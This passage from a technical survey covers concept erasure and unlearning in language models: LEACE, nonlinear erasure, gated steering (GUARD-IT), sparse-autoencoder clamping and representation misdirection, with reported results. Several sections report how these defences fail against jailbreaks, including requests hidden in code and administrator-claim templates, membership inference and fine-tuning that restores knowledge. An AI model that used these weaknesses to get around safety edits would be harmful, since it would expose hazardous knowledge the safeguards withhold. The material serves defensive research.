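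2. Take the component along the directions that covary with the concept, using the orthogonal projection $P$ onto those directions. For a yes-or-no concept there is only one, $W\delta$.
3. Undo the whitening of this component and subtract it from the original activation.

The complete formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

with a pseudoinverse in place of each inverse if the activations don't vary in some direction. For a yes-or-no concept it simplifies to

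$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

LEACE measures the concept along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the direction a least-squares probe would use, but moves the activation along the difference of means, $\delta$. Plain projection uses $\delta$ for both.

Projection changes activations in the two wide clouds much more than LEACE does. This calculation assumes that the gap between the clouds' averages is $\delta = (5, 2)$, that each cloud has standard deviations of 10 and 1 units, that half of the texts contain the concept, and that the overall average is at the origin. An activation at $(10, 0)$ is then only weak evidence of the concept, but projection would move it by 9.3 units, while LEACE would move it by 0.6. Over all activations, the root-mean-square change is 9.7 units for projection and 3.8 for LEACE.

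No affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant, can do better. Write the change as $x - r(x) = B(x - \mu)$, since adding a constant could only make it larger. For the averages to become equal, the change must remove $\delta$ entirely, so $B\delta = \delta$. If $b_i$ is the $i$-th row of $B$, then $b_i \cdot \delta = \delta_i$, and the mean squared change in coordinate $i$ is $b_i^{\top}\Sigma b_i$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

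$$\delta_i^2 = (b_i \cdot \delta)^2 \le (b_i^{\top}\Sigma b_i)(\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta)$$

so this change is at least $\delta_i^2 / (\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta)$. It reaches that minimum only when $b_i$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which gives the LEACE formula. The same argument works for any weighted sum of coordinates, so LEACE makes the smallest change under every norm that comes from an inner product.

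In practice the damage can be small. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies. Logistic probes then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee applies to the data used to compute the averages and covariances. On new texts, the averages will differ a little. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared difference, measured after whitening, scales with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. Erasing a concept from activations with thousands of dimensions therefore requires many more examples than dimensions.

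### What nonlinear predictors can still read

Suppose an activation is a single number, equally likely to be +2 or −2 with the concept and +1 or −1 without it. Both averages are zero, so the activations linearly guard the concept. A logistic probe learns a weight of zero and outputs the same probability for every activation. LEACE changes nothing because the averages are already equal. But the absolute value is 2 with the concept and 1 without it, so a predictor that ignores the sign identifies the concept perfectly.

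If the two groups are equally common here, labelling everything above 1.5 as the concept is right three times out of four, which is better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and the number of errors isn't one. A proof of linear guardedness therefore doesn't limit the accuracy of every linear rule.

Nonlinear leakage is common in real models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased gender, sycophancy and safety from the middle layer of 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to recover each concept. After erasure with LEACE, the network's accuracy was on average more than 18 percentage points above that of always guessing the more common label.

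### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

An edited activation blocks every kind of predictor only if it is statistically independent of the concept. One approach is to apply linear erasure to nonlinear features such as $x^2$, but Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this blocks only predictors that are linear in those features.

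Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. This looks for smooth functions of the activation that covary with functions of the label, and adds up the squares of the covariances it finds. In the example with +2 and −2, a function close to the absolute value would covary strongly with the label. From $n$ examples, the estimate is

$$\text{HSIC} \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

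where $K$ contains the similarity of every pair of activations, $L$ the similarity of every pair of labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. The value is high when texts with similar activations tend to have the same label. For suitable similarity measures, the true value is zero only if activation and label are independent.

In each round, Obliviator first trains a neural network to transform the activations so that their HSIC with the unwanted concept falls while their HSIC with the original activations stays high. If there are labels for a task worth preserving, it keeps their HSIC with those labels high too. It then selects functions of the new activations that covary strongly with the information to be kept and not at all with the concept, and passes them to the next round. On BERT activations from three datasets, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance, while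 the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above chance.

The loss of other information can be severe. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, ran Obliviator on BERT activations from the same kind of biographies until probes predicted gender at about chance accuracy. Accuracy on professions was then 56%, or 61% if Obliviator had used profession labels. But the loss depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss with DeepSeek-LLM-7B activations and profession labels, probably because that model keeps gender and profession more separate.

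Simai and colleagues reduced the cost with an autoencoder. An encoder $e$ turns each activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder $d$ has to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the true concept label $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z, c)$$

averaged over the data, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of erasure. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, but it has to contain everything else. Without any profession labels, this kept accuracy on professions at about 74% when gender was at chance.

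The method also comes with a theorem that if the decoder rebuilds $x$ perfectly and $z$ is independent of the concept, no other code independent of the concept retains more information about $x$. But the proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept, which is false for gender and profession. Training may also fail to achieve perfect reconstruction or independence. The 74% is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

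Putting the result back into a language model is also a problem. Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, and the autoencoder's code isn't an activation. Decoding every code with the same label would produce usable activations, and these would be independent of the concept if the codes were. When Simai and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B's writing less toxic, they instead added the difference between the non-toxic and toxic decodings to the original activation, because reconstruction errors build up as the model generates text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with a small loss of fluency. But the theorem no longer applies, because the sum still contains the original activation.

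MANCE keeps activations in their original form. It trains a small neural network to detect the concept and computes, for each activation, the direction in which a small change would most affect the network's prediction. It then keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations also vary, and takes a step that is short compared with the distance to those neighbours. These restrictions rest on the assumption that activations unlike any the model normally produces are more likely to have lost other information. After every eight steps, MANCE trains a new network to detect whatever remains of the concept. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then reduces differences in how activations vary with and without the concept, before taking these steps.

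Avitan and colleagues compared the methods on 39 combinations of model and concept. For each, they measured accuracy on a related concept worth keeping, such as profession when erasing gender, and allowed it to fall by at most three points. Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained network minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

| Method | Average leakage (points) | Combinations at chance |
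|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to natural variation | 9.8 | 11 |

The last row supports the idea behind the method. The averages for MANCE++ omit two combinations in which it exceeded the three-point limit, and those for the unrestricted version omit nine. MANCE++ takes about eight minutes per concept on a fast graphics processor, compared with seconds for LEACE, and it may not always be necessary, since linear methods were already enough for sycophancy. Its success was measured with only one type of small network, so a stronger predictor might still find the concept. The method may also have removed information that nobody tested for.

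Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations would store the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would require breaking the encryption.

### Concepts tied to something worth keeping

Erasure is harder when the unwanted concept is associated with a wanted one. He and colleagues examined this in chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive fact was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

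Suppose a linear score is 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest. It averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one, but LEACE makes these averages equal. If the score still differs by 1 between the diagnoses in both groups, images with a tube must score 0.77 lower than images without one that have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score to infer whether there is a tube. He et al. call this conditional leakage. They prove that when the two labels are associated, no edit can make the averages for images with and without a tube equal both overall and within each diagnosis, unless it removes all linear signal of the diagnosis.

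After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure. But predictors that also received the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs also fell, from 0.907 to 0.731.

A variant called TC-LEACE makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead. It restored the AUROC for collapsed lungs to 0.865, while leakage within diagnoses was 0.767, about the same as with LEACE. So LEACE had removed much of the diagnostic signal without making the tube any harder to detect when the diagnosis was known.

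The proof concerns vectors and labels in general, so it applies to language models too. Most texts about virology are also about biology, so making the average activations of virology texts and all other texts equal would remove part of the signal for biology. Making the averages equal only among biology texts avoids this. Another option is to separate the two concepts before erasing one. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) did this before applying existing erasure methods and raised accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage.

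Full independence doesn't prevent conditional leakage either. Suppose the concept and a second fact are independent coin flips, and the activation records only whether they match. The activation alone gives no information about the concept, but anyone who also knows the second fact can work out the concept.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

An erasure fitted to one set of prompts may also fail on other kinds. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests by learning small edits to its activations. One method, ReFT, learns a linear change to the residual stream, and another, LoFiT, adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. They trained on 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 harmless ones.

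Models edited with ReFT failed to refuse 6.0% of plainly worded harmful requests, and those edited with LoFiT failed to refuse 2.5%. On six kinds of jailbreak (prompts that disguise a harmful request), the failure rates were 44.3% for ReFT and 44.9% for LoFiT. When the request was hidden in code, they were 83% and 77%.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, which they saw in a two-dimensional plot of activations at layer 16. If the boundary is curved, a straight one that separates ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones can miss the disguised ones. A change in the average activation could have the same effect even if the boundary were straight. ReFT and LoFiT learn to produce refusals and don't guarantee linear guardedness, so their failure doesn't directly test LEACE.

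Their remedy, COCA, rewrites the training answers so that the model names the concepts in a request and checks whether any are unsafe before responding. They expect this to concentrate harmfulness in a direction that a linear edit can change. With the rewritten answers, the average failure rate on jailbreaks fell to 22.4% for ReFT and 10.4% for LoFiT, while scores on mathematics and programming stayed about the same. Requests hidden in code still succeeded against LoFiT 36% of the time. A separate method that applies a fixed affine edit without training had a 9.3% failure rate on jailbreaks, but its average score on mathematics and programming was only 7.3%, compared with about 44% for the models with trained edits.

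The ICML 2026 version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, repeats the claim that erasing harmful concepts without losing useful abilities is infeasible in the general nonlinear case. The theorem in the first version is too strong. It states that any edit that makes activations independent of a concept changes them more than replacing them all with their average would. As a counterexample, suppose one coordinate of the activation records the concept and another is independent of it. Setting only the first to its average erases the concept completely and leaves the second intact, so it changes the activations less than averaging both. The experiments do show that harmfulness is hard to erase from the models tested, particularly when attackers can choose the form of the request.

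### Erased activations and stored knowledge

Even after a perfect linear erasure at one layer, the next layer can make the concept linearly readable again. In the example with +2 and −2, a layer needs only two neurons to compute the absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative. A linear probe after that layer would read the concept perfectly. Later layers also combine the activations of different tokens, and a concept can be predictable from two tokens together even when it isn't from either alone, as with the coin flips above.

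Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit it to each layer in order, using activations already edited at the earlier layers, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions instead had no effect. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting each token from its overall frequency. Scrubbing a much narrower concept may have a far smaller effect, since parts of speech matter to almost every sentence, but Belrose and colleagues did not test this.

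If all the activations at some layer were jointly independent of a concept, later layers could not recover it, since they receive nothing else from the text. Facts the model has learned are different, because later layers can also supply them from their own weights. For example, when a model is asked about the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro, its early activations contain her name before it has retrieved her genre. LEACE could make the average activations for all genres equal at that stage, and later layers could still use the name to look up "historical fiction". Making those activations fully independent of genre would require erasing her name too, because the name determines the genre. As with steering, the weights also stay the same, so switching the edit off restores the original answers.

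## Suppressing a subject while the model runs

A provider that wants its model to stop discussing a subject could find the subject's direction and subtract it from the activations on every input. This needs no training, but Turani and colleagues point out three weaknesses. First, the subject may cover topics whose directions conflict. If one topic has the vector $(1, 3)$ and another $(1, -3)$, their average is $(1, 0)$, and subtracting that leaves the second coordinate unchanged, although both topics are strongest there. Second, steering every input also affects answers about unrelated subjects. Third, subtraction changes the norm (length) of the activations, which can disrupt the calculations in later layers.

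Turani and colleagues averaged the activations for a whole TOFU forget set into one vector and steered a one-billion-parameter Llama model away from it on every input. Model utility fell from 0.60 to 0.00 on both the two-author and the ten-author set. In a three-billion-parameter model, utility fell from 0.67 to 0.52 on the two-author set. The steering kept the norms unchanged, so the other two weaknesses are enough to reduce a small model's utility to zero.

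### How GUARD-IT works

GUARD-IT, the paper's own method, begins with a preparation step for each forget set. A sentence encoder, a separate language model with only 22 million parameters, turns each document into a vector, so that texts on similar topics lie close together. The k-means algorithm then groups these vectors into the number of clusters that separates them best. Finally, GUARD-IT runs the documents through the target model and stores the average activation $m_j$ at one layer for each cluster $j$, along with a single average $r$ for the retain set.

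When a question $x$ arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector $\phi(x)$, and a gate compares this vector with the centre $c_j$ of each cluster. The active clusters are those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.55:

$$K(x) = \{\, j : \cos(c_j, \phi(x)) \ge 0.55 \,\}$$

If there are none, the model runs unmodified. Otherwise, let $p$ be the average of $m_j$ over the active clusters. GUARD-IT removes the part of $p$ that lies along the retain average, so that steering doesn't push against what the two kinds of text share:

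$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

It then gives $v$ the length of a typical activation, where $\rho_f$ and $\rho_r$ are the average norms on the active clusters and the retain set:

$$\hat v = \frac{\rho_f + \rho_r}{2} \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The last step subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of this vector and restores the activation's original norm:

$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\, \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat v \rVert}$$

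For example, let $p = (2, 3)$ and $r = (4, 0)$, and let both average norms be 5. Removing the part along $r$ gives $v = (0, 3)$, and rescaling gives $\hat v = (0, 5)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the activation $h = (3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 3)$, which has a norm of 4.24. Multiplying by $5/4.24$ restores the norm to 5 and gives $h' = (3.54, 3.54)$, which is turned about 8 degrees from $h$.

Unlike projection, this rotation also moves activations that have no component along $\hat v$. For example, it turns $(5, 0)$ into $(4.90, -0.98)$, a change of 11 degrees, so only the gate protects unrelated questions. The rotation is reversible as long as the subtracted vector is shorter than the activation, because anyone who knows $\alpha \hat v$ can then calculate $h$ from $h'$. The steered layer therefore still contains all its original information, and the method works only because later layers do not use it.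 This makes the method suppression rather than representation erasure, as defined earlier.

Turani and colleagues found that steering works best about a quarter of the way through the model, at layer 4 of 16 in the smallest Llama. They suggest that facts about particular people and things appear early, and that the remaining layers can then smooth out the disturbance. Rescaling $v$ should make a given $\alpha$ have much the same effect in any model, but they used 0.2 to 0.3 for Llama, 0.5 for Gemma 4 and 1.0 for Qwen 3.5, so each new model still requires a search for a good $\alpha$.

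Using the plain difference $p - r$, without removing the part shared with retained text, gave nearly the same forgetting and utility. The answers became less fluent only at high strengths.

### What the gate does

The ungated test above removed both the clusters and the gate, so it can't show which of them had protected the model. In a second test, Turani and colleagues kept the clusters but lowered the gate's threshold to 0.3 or less, which made the gate respond to many unrelated questions. Utility and fluency then fell as the steering strength rose. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, utility stayed the same at every strength.

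This also means that utility scores for a gated method mostly measure how well the gate works, because when a question doesn't activate the gate, the model answers exactly as the original would, however crude the steering vector is.

The gate separates questions by topic, and it worked equally well when the sentence encoder was replaced with BM25, a search formula that counts shared words. This approach suits a forget set such as a novel or a person's biography, since few other questions resemble it. It is less suited to hazardous knowledge, where a student's question and an attacker's may share most of their vocabulary. Even on TOFU, some questions about retained authors score above the threshold.

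The gate also misses some questions about the forgotten authors. On the ten-author set, it activated on 86% of plain questions about them, and the unmodified model answered the rest. Adding one of seven jailbreak templates, such as a claim to be the system administrator, to the otherwise unchanged question reduced this to 74%. In a separate test, paraphrasing the questions made no measurable difference. Neither test included translated or encoded questions. Requests hidden in code were the most successful jailbreaks against the trained edits described earlier, so they would be worth testing on the gate too.

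### What GUARD-IT suppresses

GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 26.5%, close to guessing, and left it with 58.1% on MMLU. In the results published with the benchmark, a prompt alone did not lower WMDP accuracy, and representation misdirection reached 28.2% with 57.5% on MMLU. GUARD-IT did slightly better than representation misdirection on both tests without any training, but the comparison covers only one model and one of WMDP's three subjects. Turani and colleagues also chose the layer and strength by trying out combinations. If they used the same questions for the final score, it would slightly overstate how well the method works.

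To test whether the gate could do all of this alone by making the model refuse, Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to decline the question. They measured forgetting with a score that combines four measures of how readily a model reproduces the true answers or prefers them to wrong ones. For the smallest Llama and the two-author set, the score was 0.07 before unlearning and 0.62 for the retrained reference. GUARD-IT scored 0.68, slightly above the reference, while gated refusal scored only 0.13. Both methods had a utility of 0.60.

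They conclude that a refusal withholds the answer without making it less probable, whereas the rotation changes the computation behind it. That is a fair account of what the score measures, but in the control, the small model also seems to have ignored the instruction to refuse most of the time. Its answers had a word overlap (ROUGE-L) of 0.80 with the true ones, compared with at least 0.86 for the original model and 0.50 for GUARD-IT. A provider could instead return a fixed refusal whenever the gate responds. Users who see only text would then learn less than they do from GUARD-IT, although the probabilities inside the model would be unchanged.

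Models steered with GUARD-IT give fluent but often wrong answers. For example, the father of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author, is a florist, and his mother is a game developer. When asked how their work influenced him, the smallest steered model gave only the general answer that it had shaped his worldview. The middle one gave his father's occupation as chef and his mother's as florist. The largest, with eight billion parameters, gave both occupations correctly, so the suppression failed in that case.

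### Quantization, repeated requests and traces of the data

Providers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This can bring back knowledge that training had suppressed, because rounding can erase small changes to the weights. GUARD-IT doesn't change the weights. Its combined score for forgetting and utility differed by at most 0.01 between 4-bit and 8-bit weights in five of six settings. In the sixth, the smallest model on the two-author set, the score was 0.58 with 4 bits and 0.65 with 8. Turani and colleagues recomputed the steering vectors from each quantized model, so these results don't show whether vectors from the full-precision model would still work after quantization.

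Requests to forget also tend to arrive one after another. When Turani and colleagues divided the ten-author set into ten successive requests, GUARD-IT's combined score for the smallest model was 0.62 after the sixth, eighth and tenth requests. By the end, half of the combinations of training-based method and model size had dropped to zero. GUARD-IT's score is stable because each round starts from the original model and clusters all the documents received so far, but this means the provider has to keep the documents that people asked it to forget, or at least enough data derived from them to repeat the clustering.

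Steering can itself leave detectable traces. Turani and colleagues ran five membership-inference attacks, the kind of attack behind MUSE's PrivLeak score. Before unlearning, the attacks identified the forget set almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.00. With GUARD-IT active, four of them fell to about 0.25 and the fifth to 0.71. Those four flag unusually predictable text, and their scores fell below the ideal of 0.5 because the rotation had made the forgotten text less predictable than text the model had never seen. An attacker who knows about the defence can flag unusually unpredictable text instead and reach an AUROC of about 0.75.

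### Is it the vector or the gate?

Steering at run time does not always suppress knowledge. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took a direction for truthfulness from a logistic probe and added it to or removed it from the activations of Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, at a range of strengths. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose and fell as intended. But accuracy on WMDP and MMLU either stayed the same or fell on both, so the models did not lose the hazardous knowledge alone at any strength.

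Zephyr-7B is also the model on which GUARD-IT succeeded with the cybersecurity questions. The obvious differences are that GUARD-IT's vector comes from the subject itself and that its gate restricts the steering to that subject. The experiments so far vary both:

| Experiment | Vector | Gate | Target knowledge | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-IT, Zephyr-7B | Subject | Yes | WMDP-Cyber 43.1% to 26.5% | MMLU 58.9% to 58.1% |
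| GUARD-IT ungated, Llama 3B | Subject | No | Forgetting score 0.02 to 0.49 | Utility 0.67 to 0.52 |
| GUARD-IT ungated, Llama 1B | Subject | No | Forgetting score 0.07 to 0.60 | Utility 0.60 to 0.00 |
| Dang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B | Truthfulness | No | WMDP unchanged or lower | MMLU unchanged or lower |

The gate probably explains most of the difference. Without one, a push strong enough to disturb answers about computer viruses will usually disturb answers about history too. A vector taken from the subject helped somewhat in the 3B model, which lost much of the target knowledge and kept most of its utility, but it didn't help at all in the 1B model.

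An unrelated vector can also work if it is applied selectively. When Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to shift its activations only on hazardous text, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2% with the truthfulness vector and to 25.6% with a random one. This is indirect evidence about steering, since training differs from it in other ways. A direct test would use the truthfulness vector with GUARD-IT's gate.

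If many vectors can suppress a subject, one can choose the vector for what the model should do instead. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, chose refusal, for models that accept images as well as text. They took the average activation on harmful requests that a model refuses and subtracted the average on jailbreaks, which they had paired with subtly altered images that make the model comply. The resulting direction $d$ has nothing to do with the subject to be forgotten. A matrix $W$ decides which inputs receive it:

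$$h' = h + \lambda W h, \qquad W H_r = 0$$

The columns of $H_r$ are activations on prompts from the retain set, so the constraint leaves them unchanged. A least-squares fit under this constraint makes $Wh$ as close as possible to $d$ on the forget set. The matrix thus acts as a gate inside the model, without a separate encoder. However, if the retained activations span every dimension, only the zero matrix, which changes nothing, satisfies the constraint exactly. Ding and colleagues report that the method made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL forget more than trained alternatives did, with little loss of other abilities.

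### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, supplies both directions and a rough gate for each of them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time:

$$f(h) = T(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h = b + f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots + f_m v_m + \varepsilon$$

The function $T$ sets small values to zero. Each $v_i$ is the fixed, unit-length direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is that feature's strength in the current activation, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the squared size of $\varepsilon$ plus a penalty on the number of features in use. Nobody labels the features in advance, but many respond to a recognisable topic, so researchers can look for those that respond to the subject they want to suppress.

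Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on WMDP's biology questions with two small Gemma models. Their main method was clamping. Whenever a chosen feature was active on a token, they set its strength to a fixed negative value $-c$, which changes the activation by

$$-(c + f_i)\, v_i$$

and they left the token alone if the feature was inactive. Setting $c = 0$ deletes only the feature's own contribution, while a larger $c$ pushes the activation well past that point.

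One feature responded to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. It was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with more than 99% confidence. Deleting the feature had no noticeable effect. When it was clamped to about $-10$, the probability of the right answer began to fall, and by $-20$ the model gave a wrong answer more than 99% probability. The failure of deletion suggests that the knowledge did not depend on this feature alone, and that clamping worked by pushing the activation somewhere misleading.

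The order of the four options also mattered. On one question, clamping made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders, about what guessing would give, but on other questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. A test with only one order could therefore be quite misleading about how much knowledge a model had lost.

To cover more of biology, Farrell and colleagues clamped several features at once in Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE had about 16,000 features, of which around 59 are active on a typical token. They discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and kept those most often active on papers related to bioweapons. Clamping 10 features harmed general text prediction less than clamping 20 or 50. For a similar drop on WMDP, clamping lowered scores on unrelated exam questions more than representation misdirection did, but harmed general text prediction less. They concluded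 that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve substantially.

They also tested whether the direction matters, and found that it depends on the model. They still used the biology features to determine when to intervene, but pushed along unrelated features instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed biology much less than pushing along the biology directions did. In the older Gemma 2B, it worked just as well.

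A better gate made clamping far more effective. When a method reacts to single tokens, a stray word in a harmless text may activate a biology feature and trigger clamping. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) therefore first calculate the share of tokens in the whole input on which at least one chosen feature is active. They intervene only if that share is higher than in 95% of retained texts. They then clamp the chosen features on every token, including those where the features were inactive. Where the features were inactive, clamping adds the same fixed vector each time, so the method becomes much like gated steering with a sum of SAE directions.

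Muhamed and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on the 522 biology questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orders, so accuracy started at 100%. For each method they reported the lowest accuracy it reached while keeping at least 99% of the model's score on a similar selection of MMLU questions:

| Method | Accuracy on the selected biology questions |
|---|---|
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% |
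| Representation misdirection | 50.0% |
| Clamping with a gate for the whole input | 29.6% |

A gate only prevents interventions, so it cannot by itself suppress more biology, but it allows much harder clamping before performance on other subjects drops. The gated version also selects features differently and clamps more tokens, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement. These percentages are not comparable with GUARD-IT's 26.5%, because the questions are ones the model had always answered correctly.

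*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also makes clamping conditional. *CRISP* (2025) uses SAEs to try to make unlearning persistent, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs.

### Keeping the weights private

Clamping, like GUARD-IT, leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention. Turani and colleagues therefore recommend GUARD-IT for providers that keep their weights private, and do not consider it a replacement for removing the knowledge when a developer releases the weights. Farrell and colleagues similarly consider clamping potentially useful where people can reach a model only through an API.

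Even then, the provider has to protect the stored vectors as well as the weights, because the vectors derive from the material that the model is supposed to forget. However, the provider can inspect, adjust or withdraw each intervention separately, which is useful if a request turns out to be mistaken or a gate blocks too many harmless questions.

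## Training the perturbation into the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs the change to be in the weights. Fine-tuning can do this by teaching the model to produce shifted activations without outside intervention. The training data replaces the gate by teaching the model to shift its activations on text about the unwanted subject and leave them unchanged on other text. The methods differ mainly in where they shift the activations and which weights they train.

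### Representation misdirection

The WMDP benchmark came with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which most later methods build on. Li and colleagues start with two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. At a chosen layer, let $h(t)$ be the activation that the copy in training computes for token $t$, and let $h_0(t)$ be the frozen copy's activation for the same token. Before training, RMU draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it throughout. The forget loss on a hazardous text with $T$ tokens is

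$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where $c$ sets how long the target vector is. The retain loss on a harmless text is

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

and training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. The forget loss sends every token of every hazardous text to the same point, $c\,u$. If it ever reached zero, the activations at that layer would no longer depend on what the text said, and later layers would have nothing to work with.

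The forget set contains the biology papers on which the WMDP questions are based and GitHub documents about attacking computer systems, but not the questions. A lower score on the questions therefore shows that the effect extends from the training text to the knowledge in it. For the retain set, Li and colleagues first collected harmless texts on biology and computing. They got better results with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because training on text too similar to the forget set taught the model the subject again. With Wikitext, however, the retain loss does little to protect harmless knowledge close to the target.

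RMU trains only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the chosen layer and the two before it. MLPs process each token separately and appear to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Li and colleagues tried layers from the third through the last and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 for the deeper Yi-34B, about a quarter of the way through each model. GUARD-IT also worked best at about that depth. The other settings vary more between models. The scale $c$ was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the other two, and $\alpha$ ranged from 350 to 1,600, so each new model needs its own search.

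| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Conversation rating (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% to 31.2% | 44.0% to 28.2% | 7.33 to 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 49.7% to 29.0% | 7.65 to 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 52.0% to 30.8% | 8.30 to 8.17 |

MMLU accuracy fell by one to two points. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, and Zephyr-7B's score on the chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%, so the training had not damaged the model's ability to answer hazardous multiple-choice questions in general.

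The first version of the method was closer to steering, as it pushed activations on hazardous text towards a direction associated with being a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the gain came from making the activations longer, not from the direction. They replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same length, and the method worked just as well. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless biology and computing texts stayed near their original length. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers cannot process such long activations.

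The erased knowledge is hard to extract from the resulting model with a prompt. One automated attack searches for a string of 20 tokens that makes a model answer a question when added to it. The attack needed 50 steps to make the original Yi-34B answer a hazardous biology question. After RMU, 2,500 steps produced only repeated fragments such as "A More". But fine-tuning on the forget set restored the knowledge. The fragments also suggest another weakness, since training toward a random target doesn't teach the model a coherent response.

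### Adding or ablating a concept

If the length of the shift does most of the work, its direction is free to serve another purpose. Dang and colleagues tested this with two losses that replace RMU's random vector with a concept direction $v$ of length one. The first, representational addition, shifts each activation on the forget set by a fixed amount along $v$:

$$L_{\text{add}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h - (h_0 + c\,v) \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2$$

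Here $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set. The second, representational ablation, subtracts a multiple of whatever component the activation already has along $v$:

$$L_{\text{abl}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h - (h_0 - c\,(h_0 \cdot v)\,v) \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2$$

In these experiments, $h$ is the output of the MLP at layer 7, averaged over the tokens of a text. Training runs for 500 steps and changes only the down-projections (the last weight matrix of each MLP) in layers 5 to 7. The retain set is again Wikitext.

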